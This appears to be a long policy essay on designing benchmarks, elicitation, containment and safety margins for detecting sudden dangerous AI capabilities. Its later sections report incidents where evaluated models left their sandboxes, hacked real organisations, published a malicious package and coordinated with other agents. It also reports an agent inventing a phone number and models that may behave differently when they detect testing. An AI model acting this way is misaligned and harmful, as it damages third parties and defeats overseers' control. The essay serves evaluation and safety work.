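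A model that lacks only one of the skills a task requires will fail the task, then succeed as soon as it gains that skill. Scoring each skill separately is the best protection against being surprised by this. A pass-or-fail score for the task would be zero until then. An average over the skills would be high, but it would not show which skill was missing or whether the model was close to gaining it.

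DualChem, a recent chemistry benchmark, shows how easily one test can end up measuring several constructs. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, developed it with CAISI and released it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on realistic chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. The roughly 30 leading models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from experts' ratings, and the models usually answered even the questions they judged potentially dangerous.

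DualChem measures knowledge, judgement of risk and willingness to answer, and Scale reports the three separately. This matters because if a benchmark counted refusals as wrong answers, a developer could lower the score by training the model to refuse, while anyone who got around the refusal could still obtain the knowledge. A specification should state how testers count refusals and whether they switch off the model's safeguards.

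Automating the grading can also change what a benchmark measures. The International Network warns that automation favours abilities that a machine can score easily over those of real interest. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical reaction is much easier to grade than advice on why a reaction failed in the laboratory, but an amateur may need the advice more. A model could become good at giving such advice without any change in its multiple-choice score.

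### Items and their difficulty

The Network advises evaluators to avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard, because neither is useful for comparing models. That is sensible for comparison, but a benchmark for detecting new abilities also needs items that no current model can solve.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes the conflict precise. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

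1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *b*)))

These models fit AI benchmark results well, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on measuring AI. An item's information is how much one answer helps to pin down the AI model's ability. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI model's chance of success, so it is greatest when that chance is 50%.

| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of success | Information compared with a well-matched item |
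|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1% |

A specification for early warning should require items at regular steps of difficulty up to a level well above present ability. Most of the hard items provide almost no information today, so an author who wanted the most precise ranking for the least money would drop the last two rows. But if the next model's ability were four units higher, it would solve 98% of the items in the top row, which would then provide little information. The items four units above the old model would become the most informative.

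Model results cannot show how hard those items are, because an item that every model fails could be slightly too hard or far too hard. A practical substitute is the time a human expert needs to complete the item. METR's sample framework, for example, defines its cyberattack tier by tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. A benchmark could group items that take an expert fifteen minutes, an hour, four hours, two days and two weeks. This is only a rough guide, since some tasks that are slow for people are quick for a model.

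Adaptive testing reduces the cost of running a benchmark. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory to select items that match a model's ability, as some computerised school exams do, instead of giving every model the same items. But a model that seems weak receives easy items, so the test may leave out the hard ones that would reveal an isolated new skill. A standard that allows adaptive testing should therefore also require a fixed set of hard items for every model.

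The theory can also help testers notice unusual patterns of results. It predicts that a model that fails easy items will nearly always fail hard ones of the same kind. If a model instead fails most one-hour tasks but solves several two-day tasks, it may have a new ability, or it may have seen the answers. Either possibility deserves an investigation, which the average score would not have prompted.

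### The scoring rule

An all-or-nothing score gives little warning by itself, so a specification should require scores for both whether the model completed each multi-step task and how many steps it completed.

Counting steps is harder when each step depends on the one before, because a model that gets stuck at step 3 of 20 produces no evidence about the other 17. Testers can supply the result of step 3 and let the model continue, much as van Adrichem and colleagues gave models part of the answer. This yields a success rate for every step, including those the model would never reach on its own. If a model can do every step except the third, one small improvement could be enough for it to complete the attack.

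Partial credit can mislead, though. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score on exam questions improved while models were still guessing. Before relying on a step score, benchmark developers could use saved older models to test it on an ability that has already emerged. The step score would probably have given warning if it rose before the completion rate did, but it adds little if the two rose together.

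How testers combine repeated attempts also affects what they measure. Two models could each succeed on 5% of attempts at 100 tasks, one by always solving the same five and the other by having a 5% chance on each. After 50 attempts at every task, the first would still have solved only five, while the second would probably have solved about 92. A score based on one attempt per task would hardly distinguish them, although the second is far more useful to an attacker who can keep trying. A specification should therefore require several attempts at each item and report both the average success rate and the share of items solved at least once in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*.

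Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the requirement for repeated attempts. It reports an evaluation of 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, in which agents frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. It criticises the draft for treating the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and recommends making repeated attempts a basic requirement. The comment focuses on reliability, because a company wants an agent that works every time. For a dangerous ability, a single success matters more than consistency, because an attacker may need only one.

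### Results at several model sizes

Running a benchmark on several sizes of model from the same family shows how much warning it gives. Suppose each task has 20 steps, and three sizes complete none of the tasks but average 3, 6 and 11 steps. The step score rises while the completion rate stays at zero, so a tester would expect the next size to get further. If all three sizes average 3 steps, the benchmark gives no warning at these sizes. The ability may be far off, or it may be one of those that appear abruptly.

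Before a benchmark is accepted, a specification could require its developers to show that the step score varies across at least three sizes of a public model family, and to add easier items if it doesn't. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models of the same size and recipe could either mostly fail or mostly succeed by chance, so developers should test several separately trained copies of each small model where they exist.

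The developer would then run the benchmark on its own smaller models or on checkpoints from the training run, using the same procedure each time.

### The number of items and the meaning of a zero

When a model fails every trial, the natural conclusion is that it cannot do the task. The statistics support a weaker claim. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

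*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000 failures with no successes, it could still be about 0.3%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many times someone can try. The last column below gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if the true rate is at this upper limit.

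| Trials, all failures | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Even if a model fails all 100 trials, an attacker with 100 attempts could therefore still be almost certain to succeed. To show that the attacker's chance is 1% or less, testers need about 300 times as many trials as the attacker has attempts. If each trial of a long hacking task cost $20, the 30,000 trials needed here would cost $600,000. For an ability that could cause mass casualties, even a 1% chance may be too high.

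Testing each stage of a task separately can reduce the number of long trials needed. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a model succeeds in 10 of 200 trials at each, or 5%. The true rate at each stage could plausibly be as high as 8.4%, which would give a success rate of about 0.005% for the whole attack. These tests take 800 shorter trials, while 30,000 failed trials of the whole attack would still leave open a success rate twice as high. However, the calculation assumes that success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely, and that the attack has to go through these four stages. A model with an unexpected ability might find another route, so testers still need some trials of the whole task.

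The trials also have to be independent, and repeating the same few tasks does not achieve that. The comment from Princeton University cites two sources of variation that the draft of AI 800-2 distinguishes: a model's answers to the same item vary, and the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible items. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks make 100 trials, but if the model can reliably do some kinds of task and never others, repeating a task adds almost no information. A score of zero is then based on only ten tasks, and the model might be able to do up to 26% of similar ones.

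NIST AI 800-3, a companion report on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A safety assessor nearly always needs the second figure, because an attacker won't use the benchmark's questions. NIST demonstrated a method for estimating it, along with the difficulty of each item, on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The best models' score of 67% on 600 DualChem questions would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way if the questions were a random sample of their kind.

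Power analysis, which the International Network recommends for choosing the number of items, estimates how likely a test is to detect a change of a given size. If a standard is meant to detect a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6% between two models, and their results are treated as independent, an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference requires about 380 items for each model. With 200 items, the chance is only a little over half. Early warning needs a separate score for each skill, so a 600-item benchmark split equally among three skills can be too small, because each score rests on only 200 items.

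A single success is far more informative than a single failure, because one genuine success in 1,000 trials proves that the model can do the task. A specification should therefore require someone to read the record of every success. The Network notes that models sometimes score by finding solution files left in the test environment or by searching for answers online. Such a success is weak evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, although it may reveal a different ability that someone should test.

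### Protection from leaked answers

If a model's training data contained a benchmark's questions, its score can jump without any new ability. For a dangerous skill, that would be a false alarm. Testers who know that a benchmark has leaked may also dismiss a real jump.

The usual protection is to keep the questions or answers private. Scale kept DualChem's questions private, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests. NIST applies the same principle in a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme was due to begin in summer 2026 with a limited number of models and tasks, and to expand in four phases.

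Test items become less secret with use, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question that testers send. A specification can address this by dividing the items into two sets of equal difficulty, one in regular use and one in reserve. Suppose each set has 300 items, and a new model scores 67% on the regular set and 55% on the reserve. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so a leak is likely. If the model does equally well on both, any improvement over earlier models is probably real. Scores from older models, trained before any leak, can show whether the two sets are equally difficult.

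The Code also requires results to be reproducible, and private test items make this harder. A regulator could give an independent laboratory access to the items so that it can repeat the test without making them public.

### The human baseline

A score of 10% may be poor or alarming, depending on how well people do. The International Network says that human results can provide a reference point, but that they should also be statistically robust. This is difficult for the hardest items, because experts are scarce and each attempt takes days. If five experts attempt a task and all fail, up to 45% of similar experts might still succeed, by the same calculation used for a model's zero score. Such a baseline would not support the claim that a model has exceeded human ability.

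Which people to test depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. An expert baseline shows whether a model could replace a specialist. For many threats, it matters more whether a beginner with the model can do what a beginner without it cannot, which evaluators call uplift. Measuring uplift requires an experiment in which one group has the model and another doesn't. The Network's guidance excludes such studies, but RAND's suggestions include them. NIST has a separate draft on them, SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

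Because gains can be sudden, testers should measure the human baseline before any model can do the task, and include the items that are still too hard for models. If they wait until a model succeeds, they will have no agreed scale for judging the result when a decision is urgent. It will also be harder by then to find participants who don't habitually use AI in their work.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series and MLCommons

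SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, is writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards on testing AI. MLCommons reported in late 2025 that Parts 2 and 3 had advanced to publication. Part 8, the most relevant to language models, is much less advanced. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a newly registered project for which a working group had prepared a draft. A related technical report, ISO/IEC TR 42106, entered the publication stage in February 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106*.

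| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Testing techniques throughout an AI system's life cycle | Publication, late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Publication, late 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality assessment of generative AI systems that turn text prompts into text | 20.00 (new project), mid-2026 |
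| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Overview of benchmarking the quality characteristics of AI systems | 60.00 (under publication), early 2026 |

MLCommons, which contributes to Part 8, describes the part as covering what makes a benchmark useful. ISO defines the scope more narrowly, as definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing text systems, including their safety, with methods such as red-teaming. Part 8 may therefore not cover the systems whose sudden gains would matter most, such as agents that operate computers, because they do more than turn text into text.

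Documents of this kind set objectives and qualitative requirements. MLCommons describes a division of labour in which benchmarking organisations turn those objectives into precise measurements and update the measurements faster than a formal standard can change. For example, a standard may call for tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, and AILuminate supplies the prompts and scoring that make results comparable across models. Parts 2 and 3 of the series cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, which gives the benchmarks some authority without making them compulsory.

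This arrangement works better for known harms than for unforeseen abilities, because a benchmarking organisation needs an objective before it can write a test. A standard could make early warning an objective by requiring hard test items, scores for individual steps and results at several model sizes. MLCommons or a similar body could then build these features into a benchmark for any skill that regulators chose.

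### How quickly benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. The top score on FrontierMath rose from about 25% in December 2024 to 94% by September 2026.

DualChem will probably be useful for only a short time too, because the best models already scored 67% when it was released. If the odds of a correct answer rose as quickly as they did on FrontierMath, the top score would pass 90% in about eight months. This is only a rough guide, because models may improve more slowly at chemistry than at mathematics. Scores can also level off below 100% because some of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%.

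Saturation can be a good or a bad sign, depending on what a test measures. MLCommons compares its work to car safety ratings, and notes that the share of cars with five stars in one large market grew from negligible to more than 86% over several decades. A safety test that nearly every car passes has partly achieved its purpose, even if it no longer identifies the safest car. On a test of a dangerous ability, high scores mean that models already have the ability and that testers can no longer measure how much it increases.

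Formal standards take too long to write to keep up with how quickly benchmarks saturate. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of work on Part 8 to 12 September 2025 in *Artificial intelligence*, and it still listed the document as a newly approved project ten months later, in July 2026. If the drafters had named a benchmark on the first day, it could have been close to saturation by then, and every developer would also have known which test to train for.

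A standard can state the properties an acceptable benchmark must have and leave the names of benchmarks to a separate list that is easier to change. The properties could include a definition of the ability being measured, a minimum number of items for each skill, a sealed reserve set and a group of items that no tested model has solved. Each entry on the list should give an exact version, since the International Network advises evaluators to number versions so that they can trace every result to the test that produced it. Each entry should also have an expiry condition. For example, a benchmark could leave the list once any model solves a fifth of the previously unsolved items, while the benchmark can still measure a more capable model.

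## Searching for unlisted abilities and drawing out full performance

A benchmark can detect only the abilities that its designers thought to include. If a model learns to do something else, it can get ordinary scores on every test, and the testers won't learn of the new ability. A standard can reduce this risk by requiring testers to search for unlisted abilities. It then has to specify how thoroughly they must search and how hard they must try to draw out the model's best performance. In 2026, models under test broke into real computer systems, so a standard also has to specify how testers keep a model contained.

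### Open-ended testing and expert red-teaming

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, with the aim of finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties" (Safety and Security chapter, Measure 3.2).

This duty is limited to testing that helps signatories understand a systemic risk they have already identified. The Code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but they may never search for an ability that fits none of the risks on their list. The duty is part of the full assessment, which a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market, whereas the lighter tests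 at trigger points during training can be entirely automated.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and follow up on whatever looks interesting. A virologist who gets a surprisingly good answer can ask something harder, whereas most benchmarks use the same questions whatever the model answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that red-teaming takes longer than automated testing but can examine complex scenarios in more depth.

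The assessments that the Forum describes mostly check for capabilities that developers specified in advance. The exception is a qualitatively new capability, such as operating a computer, which may need a separate assessment even if the model does worse than others on ordinary benchmarks. Experts then judge whether the new capability removes an obstacle to serious harm. This procedure is sensible, but it starts only after someone has noticed the capability.

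METR's sample framework treats exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and the integration of findings as separate parts of a developer's work. Integration is easy to neglect, so a standard could require the developer to build a repeatable test for every newly confirmed ability. The developer could then measure that ability in its next model instead of having to discover it again.

### Open-world evaluation

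*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of testing agents on a few long, messy tasks, usually in real-world settings. Testers may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are studying, such as a CAPTCHA. They judge the result mainly by reading the record of what the agent did.

In their first test, the researchers asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent combined the model Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer. The researchers were more interested in whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process than in its programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

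People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. The record also showed that the agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form. No one had set out to test for this, and a pass-or-fail score would not have shown it.

Open-world tests are good at showing that an ability exists, but much worse at showing how reliable it is or which of two models is better, because there may be only one run. Websites change, so nobody can repeat the test exactly, which makes it hard to meet the Code's requirement that results be reproducible. Kapoor and colleagues published their full logs, which at least lets others check the analysis. Someone also has to choose the task, so any unexpected abilities the test reveals will mostly be close to what the testers already had in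 mind. A standard could use open-world tests to discover abilities, then benchmarks to measure them.

### What an assessor can check about a search

An assessor cannot repeat a search and expect the same findings, but can check how the team carried it out.

| Feature of the search | What an assessor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Time sheets and computer logs | What more time would have revealed |
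| Expertise | The searchers' qualifications and earlier work | Whether a different specialist would have noticed more |
| Access | Which version the team tested, with which tools and safeguards | What the model could do with tools the team lacked |
| Coverage | The subjects and tools the team tried, and the share of records it examined | Abilities in subjects that nobody listed |
| Stopping rule | Whether the team wrote the rule down beforehand and followed it | Whether the next hour would have produced a discovery |

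The Code addresses the first three. It suggests that evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years of relevant work experience. They must get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. The Code sets no stopping rule for open-ended testing, so a team could stop when the time runs out even if it is still making discoveries every day.

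A better rule would be to stop only after a set number of hours without a new discovery, such as 400. If discoveries come at random and at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as one every 133 hours, at 95% confidence. After release, 100,000 people who each spend an hour with the model will together search for 250 times as long as those 400 hours. Most will be less skilled than the team, but some may know things that it didn't.

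Using two teams that don't communicate gives a rough estimate of how many abilities both missed. If one finds 12 unexpected abilities, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams found 16 different abilities, so about four are probably still undiscovered. The calculation assumes all the abilities are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to miss the hardest ones, so the true number is likely to be higher.

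An assessor could also test the search team by planting abilities in a model and counting how many the team finds. The Code's list of evaluation methods includes model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a particular property in order to study it. A team that finds eight of ten planted abilities has shown some skill, but with so few trials its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planted abilities may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

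No amount of checking can establish that a search missed nothing, so an assessor should not certify that a model has no dangerous abilities beyond those found. The certificate can truthfully record that a qualified team searched for a given number of hours, with specified tools and a specified stopping rule, and list what the team found.

### Elicitation step by step

A search or a benchmark can also miss an ability because the testers used the model badly. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve and give the model tools like those it will have in normal use. Testers can apply the attacker standard to a known threat, but an unlisted ability has no relevant attackers to match, so testers searching for one could use the strongest elicitation they have developed for any listed risk.

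The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers had reported. It records measures such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts at a question in some weapons-related tests.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as an experiment. In practice, an evaluator would work through it roughly as follows:

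1. Divide the test items into three separate groups: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test.
2. Try the exploratory items by hand and read the answers. If the results are much worse than the developer's published scores, check whether the provider is running a degraded version of the model.
3. Use the tuning items to improve the instructions, the format and the settings, including how much the model reasons before it answers. A person or another AI model can suggest the changes.
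4. Record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that didn't help.
5. Fix the configuration, including whether the model's safeguards are on, and run the final items several times each.

Testers must not look at the final items during tuning. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose testers try 20 prompts, each on 50 items, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 18% by luck. For a dangerous ability, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable. If the next model has a true success rate of 18%, it will seem to have made no progress.

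Dividing the items also leaves fewer for the final test. A benchmark with 100 items might keep 25, and a model that fails all 25 could still succeed on up to 11% of similar items. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. A standard should therefore set a minimum number of items for the final test.

### How much elicitation can change a result

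The Network warns that poor elicitation can make an estimate significantly wrong, but it doesn't say by how much. The App Store test gives some recent evidence. In an ordinary chat window, Claude Opus 4.6 could have explained how to publish an app, and once it had a browser, a command line and the necessary accounts, it published one without any further training.

In the incident with the login details, the agent asked for help and needed only a little to recover, but a test that allowed none might have recorded a failure. Later in the run, the agent began handing routine checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes. Kapoor and colleagues report that its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the lower rate, a fixed budget would have paid for more than eleven times as many hours. A tester who ended the run early to save money would have missed both the change in how the agent worked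 and the fall in cost.

Further training can have a larger effect. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although their base models had nearly the same loss. That gain shows how much ability a developer's full training effort can add to similar base models, rather than how much a tester could draw out in a few weeks. Snell and colleagues found that modest fine-tuning also revealed abilities in models too weak to show them otherwise.

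These results use different units and concern different abilities, so a tester cannot add a single correction to every default score. A standard could instead require testers to report the default score, the best score and the results at several levels of effort in between. If the score rises from 4% to 9% to 17% each time run-time computing doubles, more computing would probably raise it further. If it rises from 4% to 9% and then levels off at 10%, the testers have probably exhausted that method, though a new tool could still raise the score. The next section covers the safety margin, including how much to allow for such gains.

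Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The Network warns that they may do so without any visible sign. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but did not show it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a success is much less ambiguous, because a model that completes a task can do it whether or not it detected the test.

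### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models used a previously unknown software flaw, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Staff from METR and Redwood Research then examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

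Anthropic responded by searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

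The third set of incidents took place at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In late July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, had not told them what they were forbidden to do there.

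All these tests were designed to find hacking ability, and the models had plenty of it, but the testers had not expected where the models would use it. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had not predicted the incidents from its pre-release tests. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. An open-ended search should therefore vary the test conditions as well as the ability being tested.

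The incidents also show how easily a developer can miss rare behaviour in its own records. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five records drawn at random from all 141,006 runs would have had about a 0.02% chance of including one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required about 55,000 records. The Code also requires signatories to provide any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but they can do so only after someone has found it.

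Developers therefore need automated searches, which also have gaps. Anthropic's first search left out a set of records from runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An assessor could catch this kind of gap by comparing the list of all test runs with the list of runs the developer searched.

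### Containment requirements

Testers normally choose precautions to suit the danger they expect. That doesn't work in a search for unknown abilities, because the model may be more capable than anyone predicted. Testers also often switch off safeguards in dangerous-capability tests to see what the underlying model can do. A standard for such tests therefore needs its own containment requirements.

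The Code addresses only part of the problem. Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems. This protects the developer's model, but in several of the 2026 incidents the model file never left those systems and the victims were outside organisations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. A standard could turn most of them into requirements:

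- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The evaluator tests the sandbox itself for weaknesses before using it.
- Every task is solvable in principle, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are allowed, and they forbid internet use instead of merely claiming that there is none.
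- A monitor watches the run as it happens, stops it if the model goes outside the limits, and alerts a person.

Benchmark items must also be solvable. Items that no current model can solve are useful for early warning, but a person should first confirm that each has a solution.

Monitoring has to be live because damage can happen quickly. In the App Store test, the researchers checked the agent daily, which was reasonable for a breathing app. Anthropic's malicious package was online for only about an hour, so a daily check could have come too late.

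Most of this is ordinary conformity assessment, unlike judging whether a search was complete. An assessor can check whether a connection is closed, whether the instructions state the limits, and whether the monitor stops a trial run. But the OpenAI models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, which an inspection against a list would not have found. Several independent barriers are safer than one, because a model that gets past the first may still trigger an alarm at the second.

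Containment also limits what testers can discover. An agent in a sealed sandbox could not have published an app in the real App Store, and the British institute had a reason for allowing internet access. A standard could require testers to measure the model's hacking ability in a sealed environment first. They would open only the connections that a particular open-world task needs, and only after showing that they could detect and stop any run that went beyond those connections.

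## Safety margins and the timing of repeat tests

Once testers have drawn out a model's best performance, someone has to decide whether the score is low enough and when to test again, and each decision affects the other. A developer that tests every month can let a model come closer to the limit than one that tests every year, because the score has less time to rise unnoticed. But if abilities can improve suddenly, even a margin that looks wide may disappear between two tests.

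### Guard bands

No measurement is exact, so a product that measures slightly inside a limit may really be outside it. ISO/IEC Guide 98-4, *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, explains how to allow for this. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes the same text as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

An assessor who accepts every product that measures inside the limit will accept some that measure right at it, and each of those has about a 50% chance of actually being outside it. To reduce this risk, the guide sets a stricter limit for the measured value than for the true one. Metrologists call the gap between the two limits a guard band. Its width depends on the standard uncertainty, which is roughly the typical size of the measurement error.

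Suppose a risk tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the standard uncertainty is 4 percentage points, about what 156 independent tasks would give. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50%, the assessor needs a result at least 1.64 standard uncertainties below it:

50 − 1.64 × 4 = 43.4

The model therefore passes only if it scores 43.4% or less. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 2.33 and the highest passing score is 40.7%. These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and that the assessor knew little about the model beforehand.

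A guard band makes it less likely that a model over the limit will pass, but more likely that a model within the limit will fail. A model with a true rate of 52% would pass about 31% of the time without the guard band and less than 2% of the time with it. But a model with a true rate of 42% would fail 36% of the time instead of 2%. Testing on more tasks makes these wrongful failures less common. With 625 tasks, the standard uncertainty is only 2 points, and a model can pass with a score of up to 46.7%.

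A guard band can also protect the party under test. In one of the guide's examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a 100 km/h limit before they issue a ticket. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they should ticket only drivers whose measured speed is about 107 km/h or more. A regulator might face a similar burden if it had to disprove a presumption of conformity. In the hacking example, it would need a score of at least 56.6% to be 95% confident that the model was over the limit. A score between 43.4% and 56.6% would be inconclusive, so a standard has to specify in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. In OIML's text, the choice of limits is a business or policy decision.

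The guide assumes that testers have corrected for every significant systematic error they know of, meaning one that pushes all the results in the same direction. Weak elicitation is such an error because it nearly always lowers the score. Repeating a test a thousand times with the same poor prompt would narrow the guard band but leave the error in place. The guide also assumes that the property being measured has essentially one true value. A model's success rate changes with its tools and run-time computing, so it has a single true value only once the standard specifies both.

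### Allowances for weak elicitation and growth

An assessor can subtract a further allowance for weak elicitation, and another for growth before the next test. Suppose that better prompts and tools usually add 6 points to a first result, and that scores on the hacking tasks have been rising by 2 points a month. If the next test starts in three months and takes a month to run, the score could rise by 8 points before anyone sees a new result.

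| Reason for the allowance | Points subtracted | Highest passing result |
|---|---|---|
| None (the limit itself) | 0 | 50% |
| Measurement uncertainty | 6.6 | 43.4% |
| Weak elicitation | 6 | 37.4% |
| Growth over four months | 8 | 29.4% |

A model that scored 40% would pass with the guard band alone but fail with all three allowances. The allowances for elicitation and growth are also uncertain. If each has a standard uncertainty of 3 points and the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √(4² + 3² + 3²), or 5.8 points. The guard band then widens to 9.6 points, and the highest passing result falls to 26.4%.

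A developer could base the elicitation allowance on the gap between the score it reported for each earlier model and the best score anyone has since obtained from that model on the same test. It could base the growth allowance on the trend across recent models or on its registered forecasts. An average is a poor basis if progress comes in jumps. If the score rose by 3, 5, 4 and 19 points between successive tests, an allowance equal to the average, about 8 points, would have been too small for the 19-point rise. The largest past rise is a safer choice, though the next one could be larger.

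### Why a steep curve leaves little warning

The calculation above treats every percentage point the same. On a test with an all-or-nothing score, a point near the top of the curve may represent much less progress than a point near the bottom. In the earlier example, a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. Suppose that each fourfold increase in training compute halves the chance of failing a step. The table shows how far four models are from completing half the tasks.

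| Tasks completed | Average failed steps out of 20 | Compute needed to reach 50%, as a multiple of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 34 |
| 12% | 2 | 9 |
| 29% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 43% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The guard band for measurement uncertainty covers only a 1.4-fold increase in compute, and the full margin of 20.6 points covers no more than a threefold increase. If a model just passes at 29.4% and its successor has four times the compute, the successor will complete about 55% of the tasks, and a developer who followed the rule exactly will have had no warning.

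Low scores have the opposite problem, because they hide large differences. On the same assumptions, a model that completes 0.1% of tasks would need about 74 times its compute to reach the limit, roughly twice the multiple for a model at 1%. A 156-task test could hardly distinguish the two. If an ability has a threshold, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues, the score stays at chance until the model crosses that threshold, so a margin on the score gives no warning.

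### Margins on compute or on completed steps

Developers can set the margin on a quantity that changes more evenly than the score, such as training compute. METR has written a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. Under the template, a company sets limits on benchmark scores and checks that its models stay below them. The limits are conservative because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous abilities. The company also uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take a model above the limits. If a model exceeds the limits, or if the company has trained it on more biological data than is typical, stricter measures take effect.

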